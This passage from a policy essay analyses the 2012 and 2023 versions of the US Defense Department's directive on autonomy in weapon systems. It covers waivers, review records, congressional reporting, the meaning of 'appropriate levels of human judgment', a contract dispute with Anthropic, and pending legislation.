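The dispute over "unintended engagement" is harder to settle. The 2012 directive defined the term as the use of force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that operators didn't intend to target. The 2023 version replaces "resulting in damage to" with "against" and changes "operators" to "commanders or operators". Human Rights Watch fears that the definition now covers only attacks on the wrong target and leaves out other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that in turn hurts civilians. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the term to cover anything a weapon targets that it wasn't designed to target.

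Both are partly right. If an autonomous weapon fires at an airliner and misses, nothing is damaged, so the 2012 definition arguably doesn't apply, while the 2023 definition clearly does. But if a weapon hits its intended target, a bridge, and the blast also cuts a water main, the 2012 wording covers the water main more naturally. The 2023 definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase that Human Rights Watch omits when it quotes the two versions. So any narrowing would affect incidental damage that commanders consider acceptable, which the 2012 text probably wasn't meant to count either.

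### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an "escape clause from the approval process entirely". Neither edition defines urgent need, limits how long a waiver lasts or requires the officials to review the weapon later.

The 2012 text allowed the two under secretaries "and" the Chairman to request a waiver, which suggests that all three had to agree. The 2023 text uses "or" in its list of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews and the Vice Chairman, so any one of the four can now ask alone, even if the others would have refused to approve the weapon. The Deputy Secretary still decides whether to grant the request.

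The 2012 directive also barred the Deputy Secretary of Defense from waiving the legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause omits that bar. The legal review is still required, because the waiver covers only the approval requirement and the section on senior review. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 text separately requires the military departments and other developers to ensure that a legal review takes place for any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. The Deputy Secretary can now waive the senior officials' check that this review happened. A waiver might also leave the department's general counsel out of the process, because the directive gives that office its part in reviewing particular weapons through the senior review.

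For the same reason, a waiver does not remove the testing duties. A weapon with a waiver would still need realistic tests and trained operators, but the senior officials would not have to verify either before it went into use.

The January 2026 memo set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Holland & Knight's summary lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the board may remove. Because the directive isn't a statute, the board could apparently waive the directive's testing requirements, which the Deputy Secretary's waiver doesn't cover. A Senate committee has proposed writing the review process into law, which would stop the board from waiving that process, though not necessarily the testing requirements.

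### The record of reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet had to put any weapon through senior review. Breaking Defense suggested two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had waived the requirement for any that did. At least two others are possible. Candidate weapons may still have been in the experimental stage, which doesn't require review, or a program that needed a review may never have asked for one, since the acquisition process at the time didn't prompt anyone to check.

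The department has since become less forthcoming. At the January 2023 briefing, the official said staff were "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fall under the directive, but declined to comment on individual systems. That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still silent on these reviews.

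The Congressional Research Service also changed its account. Its November 2022 edition, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, because the United States wasn't known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The March 2026 edition drops that statement and says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed such weapons. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct denial from the department.

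The department's silence doesn't show that reviews have taken place, because under a policy of not discussing individual weapons it would give the same answer whether or not they had. But the 2019 statement is now too old to support the common claim that no weapon has ever gone through the process.

### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has responded with three reporting requirements, each in an annual defense authorization act. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the department to report changes to the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a comprehensive annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

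Under Section 1066, the defense committees should get an answer to the question that the department won't answer in public. The Congressional Research Service describes all three laws in its March 2026 edition but doesn't mention any report or waiver made under them. Its summaries also don't mention any requirement to publish them, so a report or waiver could exist without the public knowing.

Section 1061 adds a permanent section, 130g, to title 10 of the US Code. Its heading, as given in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, refers to waivers under department "guidance related to autonomy in weapon systems". That wording is broad enough that the notification duty would probably still apply if the department replaced the directive with a document under another name. It is less certain to cover waivers by the Barrier Removal Board, whose power to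 waive testing comes from a memo on AI strategy.

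## Judging what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every weapon covered by the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither edition defines the phrase. The fullest official explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a white paper for United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper predates the 2023 edition, but the sentence it explains is the same in both editions.

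The paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better, as with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. According to the paper, such cases will become more common as the technology improves. The appropriate level can therefore fall over time.

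The paper also separates judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve its recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can improve judgment by freeing the operator to think about the wider situation. The paper cites an Air Force system that usefully takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The analogy is weak because no pilot wants to hit the ground, whereas people can disagree about whether something is a proper target.

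According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. This involvement includes determining that the use will be careful and lawful. A commander can do all of this before launch. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

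The 2018 paper suggests ways to make such attacks lawful with fairly simple machines. A commander could confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery can target an area, or use one that responds only to signals that civilian objects don't normally emit, such as those of an enemy radar. But circumstances can change after launch. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire before the weapon strikes, the paper counts the strike as potentially "unintended", even against an authorized target. That gives commanders a reason to keep missions short or to be able to recall the weapon.

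### Two misreadings

The directive requires senior review of some autonomous weapons, but it is commonly misread as banning them. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* came close to this misreading by treating the list of uses exempt from senior review as a list of permitted uses, which made ordinary senior approval a "waiver" of a prohibition. In an essay for ICRAC, Gubrud recounts that a Defense Department spokesman told him the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

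The other misreading, which the department has encouraged, is that the directive requires a human "in the loop". In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is false of Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes if it means that a person selects each target. If it means only that a person decided to use the weapon, it describes almost any weapon, even the Harpy, which finds its target radars without an operator.

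### What critics want and what the Pentagon replies

In 2013 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. They accepted that "appropriate" was hard to define but thought the department would have to define it if it wanted more autonomy in its weapons. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch complained that the directive still didn't make clear what level was appropriate or who would decide.

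The second half of that complaint is only partly right, because when a weapon goes to senior review, the reviewing officials decide whether its design allows enough human judgment. But a dozen supervised guns defending a base against missiles would be exempt from that review, so the question from 2013 still has no public answer.

Gubrud suspected that the appropriate level might mean only deciding to dispatch a robot and letting it choose its targets. The American papers of 2018 and 2020 largely confirm this. Gubrud also predicted that commanders would have the duty to obey the laws of war but that atrocities would be blamed on technical failures. The United States replies that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force. This principle is sound but hard to apply when a commander properly uses a tested, approved weapon and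 it destroys a bus.

Even a precise definition would not satisfy some critics. The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, while Human Rights Watch and the clinic want all such weapons banned. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant".

The critics also object that the 2023 text removed several references to "control", including one to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch prefer that word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon doing harm. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had removed the word "for technical accuracy", because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

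Neither side is very convincing about this deletion. The old phrase was about hackers or enemies seizing a weapon, so removing it doesn't reduce the operator's role in an attack. But for the same reason, nobody was likely to confuse the phrase with human judgment.

Supporters say the standard has to be flexible because the context varies. A person can't approve every shot against a salvo of missiles but may have plenty of time to study a parked truck. The United States adds that fixed international standards could soon be obsolete, since a weapon too indiscriminate to use today might one day put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives. This is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons, but a weaker one against publishing worked examples, which the department could revise as the technology changed.

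Supporters also value the review process. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2023 edition put in place "the mechanics to actually execute" the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the policy exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agrees that the directive "facilitates" their development, but sees this as a fault. The two sides mostly agree about what the policy does and disagree about whether the United States should build these weapons.

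### One munition under two standards

Many states and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control" to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The difference is easier to see with the loitering munition described earlier, which a crew launches to destroy any tank of a particular model. Suppose surveillance has found no civilians in a small area of desert, and the commander then confines the munition to that area for half an hour.

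The directive requires senior review of the munition, but the munition could well meet the requirement for human judgment, because the commander has decided why, where and when to attack and has limited how long the search can last. The 2020 US position doesn't require anyone to know which tanks the munition will find.

Whether the munition meets a standard of "meaningful human control" depends on what "meaningful" means. It fails if a person must approve each tank as a target, but it might pass if tight limits on time and place are enough. This supports the United States' objection that people interpret human control in different ways. Human Rights Watch would probably reject the munition. In 2013 the group was willing to exempt Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome from its proposed ban because they carry out a preset sequence in a structured environment, and a munition that roams a battlefield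 is much less predictable.

Now suppose the commander lets the munition search a whole province for a week. This use would probably fail under either reading of meaningful human control. It should also have trouble under the directive, because the commander's information would soon be out of date, but the directive sets no fixed limits, so the officials could still approve it. If the munition targeted soldiers instead of tanks, the directive would again leave the decision to the officials, while Human Rights Watch would ban it however small the area or short the search.

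"Meaningful" is therefore no more precise than "appropriate". Most of the extra restraint in the critics' proposal comes from the separate ban on targeting people. Some weapons already in use would also fail a strict requirement for human control. The American paper cites the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that senses programmed categories of target and guides itself to them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

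In the AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its contract barred using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow use for "all lawful purposes", designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The Arms Control Association calls the department's actions "unprecedented" and "coercive".

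Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons with senior approval. An "any lawful use" clause is looser than the directive, because the directive is not a law. A supplier that accepts the clause has to rely on the department to keep its own policy.

The department's public position, as the official told NOTUS, is that a human is always in the loop. If so, a contract barring fully autonomous weapons should have restricted the department little, which makes the dispute harder to understand. The same official added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The department most likely objected to a supplier setting limits at all. This fits Nguyen's description of the fight as partly over who controls a system once the military has deployed it.

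Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's 27 February rejection of the limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because the directive stayed in force and the Pentagon can refuse a contract term without approving a weapon. But the Pentagon did reject a safeguard that it could not have rewritten by itself.

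### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, so the deadline was 3 September. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be current. The reason for the delay is not publicly known. Outsiders can't sue to enforce the deadline because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

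The department has moved faster on other parts of its drone policy. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January and have it operating by October 2027. The reported milestones do not include an update to the directive.

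In NSPM-11, the White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents annual reviews as a way to keep pace with AI. Previously, the department had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years, as Horowitz explained in 2023.

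Horowitz thinks an update makes sense and notes that people expected one before the memorandum. In his essay alongside Nguyen's, he finds more continuity than change in NSPM-11 and suggests that the new directive could be easier for the public to understand. He is less sure that anyone will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It emphasizes that commanders and agency heads are accountable, which is a different requirement, because a commander can be accountable for an attack that nobody had a chance to judge. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. If the department took that literally, the new directive could be stricter than the old one for some weapons, such as a munition that is very hard to correct because it has lost its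 radio link.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. They covered friendly fire and enemy manipulation, as well as whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the department's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. In the letter, Gallego warns against curtailing human judgment but does not ask what level is appropriate. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to the senator the following week.

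### Congress's proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee has come closer to explaining "appropriate levels of human judgment." Its draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the phrase into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

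The draft also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aims to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

Under the Senate text, operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon needs a fail-safe that allows manual control and must record the data and logic behind its target selection. The committee would also set up a repository of failures and near misses and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

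The bill's requirements would rule some designs out, though NOTUS is right that it still doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. The loitering munition would need some means of intervention, which the 2023 text doesn't require of every autonomous weapon. Much would depend on whether a timer that ends the mission counts as a way to terminate it, or whether an operator must be able to stop it at any moment. But the bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

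The House Armed Services Committee's version is less specific about weapons and leaves more to the Pentagon. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend the directive to software that supports or recommends decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He is concerned because human planning teams have built-in checks, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan.

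The war with Iran made the proposal more urgent. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people work in parallel, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone had to check a target, but the pace does raise the concern, described in the white paper, that operators approve recommendations by reflex. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

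Congress does not appear to have enacted either version by early December 2026. In the summer, the Arms Control Association called the Senate provisions' final passage uncertain. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, which is an argument for leaving the details to the department. Horowitz, who wrote the last update, would still like a law that makes humans central to decisions about force. If only the House version survives, it will require the update that the president has already ordered and add targeting software to it.
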